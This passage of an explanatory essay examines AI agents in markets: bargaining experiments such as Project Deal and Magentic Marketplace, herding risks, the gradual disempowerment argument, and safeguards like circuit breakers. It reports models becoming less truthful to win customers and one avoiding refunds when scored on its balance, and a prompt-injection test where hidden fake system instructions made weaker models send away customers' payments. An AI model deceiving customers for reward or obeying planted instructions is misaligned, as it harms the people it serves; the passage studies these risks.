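Financial authorities have been more worried about herding. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using the same few models or data could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that trading models might learn to cause market stress because it is profitable. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned about reliance on a small number of AI suppliers and said that most authorities were at an early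 stage of monitoring it. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI. None of these warnings describes an actual crash caused by shared AI models.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell, and for how much. The agents then bargained with each other on Slack without consulting anyone.

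Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged the goods in only one run, an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Haiku made about two fewer deals than people represented by Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about an eighth of the price on each deal. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

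Users showed little sign of noticing the price gap. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The price gap is more certain, though Anthropic notes that its estimate could be too high if Opus also picked better opportunities.

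A firm with a weak purchasing agent would have the same trouble, since it sees the price it paid but not the price a better agent would have got. It could find out by having two agents seek quotes for the same order.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger market that Microsoft researchers simulated. In its bigger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. If her order met every requirement, she gained twice the average price minus what she paid. If anything was missing, she lost what she paid.

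When the market showed each agent the three best matches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, both models did worse, but still better than picking the cheapest restaurant that served the dish. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

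The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. A restaurant in such a market gains more from answering a second sooner than from cutting its price. When a business hid fake system instructions in its description, some weaker models (GPT-4o and two small open models) often sent it all their customers' payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. These models are now old, and newer ones may well compare offers more carefully. A market can also reduce the advantage of being first, for example by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together.

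### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, carry the effects of delegation much further. They argue that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling, because each firm that hands over a little more gains an advantage over those that don't. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and governments now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
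2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work and thinking.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and these systems drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
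6. If enough of these systems drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not be able to recover.

The economy depends on people today. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Someone can buy coffee because thousands of people work to supply it and because she earns money from her own work.

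What happens when that dependence ends is harder to test, but governments funded by oil revenue offer partial evidence because they need less from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, which supports the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the drift is not inevitable.

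The evidence that competition forces firms to remove people is mixed. The hotel study suggests that a slow human check can be costly. But the car-parts retailer would have lost money on new products if it had ignored its buyers, and all 15 businesses that Andon Labs gave to AI agents in November 2026 made a loss. Knight Capital lost $460 million partly because nothing stopped its software in time. For now, firms that give up control too early can also lose out to competitors. Better agents would reduce that risk, so these results are better evidence of how quickly firms will hand over control than of how much they will eventually hand over.

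AI agents sometimes cause harm in pursuit of a reward. El and Zou's models became less truthful as they learned to win customers, and Claude Opus 5 avoided paying refunds when it was judged only on its bank balance. But GPT-6 Astra had a higher balance than Opus 5 without lying, so misconduct isn't always more profitable. Companies also try to influence the law, as RealPage did when it sued to block a ban New York had passed on its kind of software.

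No direct evidence supports the last step, which depends on human work losing almost all its value. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A serious accident, a shortage of money or a new law could break that pattern. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure from companies, culture and government would make such a law harder to pass each year.

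The economic argument that firms must serve people or go bankrupt, because demand comes from people, holds only while people have money to spend. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 20. Workers still earn 60, which buys as much as before but only a fifth of what the economy now produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would begin if AI companies then outbid people for land and energy, so that 60 no longer bought the same housing and heat.

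Besides wages, people can receive income from profits through shares, pension funds and government payments funded by taxes. How much they receive therefore depends largely on who owns the companies, and on whether courts ever accept the companies without members that Shawn Bayern described. Even human owners may have little influence if they let agents reinvest every pound.

Law can also remove the disadvantage of being careful. If only one broker has to check its orders, it may lose business to faster rivals, but the SEC's rule requires every broker with direct market access to check. Delaware's requirement that directors be human works the same way. But firms can move to places with looser rules, as LoPucki warned.

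Agents could also make markets more competitive, since a customer's agent can question thirty shops in the time a person takes to visit two. The Magentic results show that this works only if the agent compares the answers. More competition would help customers, but it would also increase the pressure on firms to cut out slow human decisions, so it eases concerns about prices more than concerns about control.

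### Circuit breakers, diversity and incident reports

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for people to work out what had happened, but long enough for buyers to place new orders. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, followed by an orderly reopening. A pause in one market doesn't protect the others, and some shares kept falling that afternoon. Too many pauses can also make it hard to work out what funds are worth, as happened on 24 August 2015, when automatic rules halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times.

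An online shop could use the same idea by holding any price rise of more than 20 percent until a person has checked it. Circuit breakers like this are good at stopping sudden feedback but don't help against slow or shared errors. This one would have caught the price rises on the book about flies on the first day, but not the small monthly overcharges that economists attribute to rental software.

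Using different models is meant to reduce shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so diversity need not reduce accuracy much. But using several leading language models may add less variety than it seems to. Averaging three forecasts with independent errors of the same size cuts the typical error by 42 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.78, the middle of the range in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, averaging cuts it by only 8 percent.

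A firm that wants to differ from its rivals probably gains more from using different information, or from keeping some choices with people, than from using a different vendor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI-assisted code in programming contests had become more alike in style, while the overall approaches, which people still chose, stayed varied. This is a correlation and may not carry over to business, but it suggests that a firm that sets its own strategy and delegates the details will differ more from its rivals than one that asks a model for both. But no single firm has much reason to seek variety. In the hiring example, a firm that went back to its own evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm would get 59.6 instead of 59.7.

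Incident reports let one firm learn from another's accident. The SEC's account of Knight Capital describes the forgotten server, the ignored emails and the missing limit, all of which another broker can check for. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* shows that regulators published preliminary findings on the flash crash within 12 days and a full report in September. They could reconstruct the crash because exchanges record who made each trade and when. But Kirilenko and colleagues say that after they published their first results, the CFTC closed off academic access to the data they needed for further research.

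Most automated prices and hiring decisions leave no shared record of this kind. Firms also can't report problems they don't know about. Two employers that use the same algorithm and hire people worth 59.7 can't tell that they could have hired people worth 60.1, and neither knows whom the other rejected. A regulator could detect the problem by collecting rejections from several employers and checking whether the same people appear on every list.
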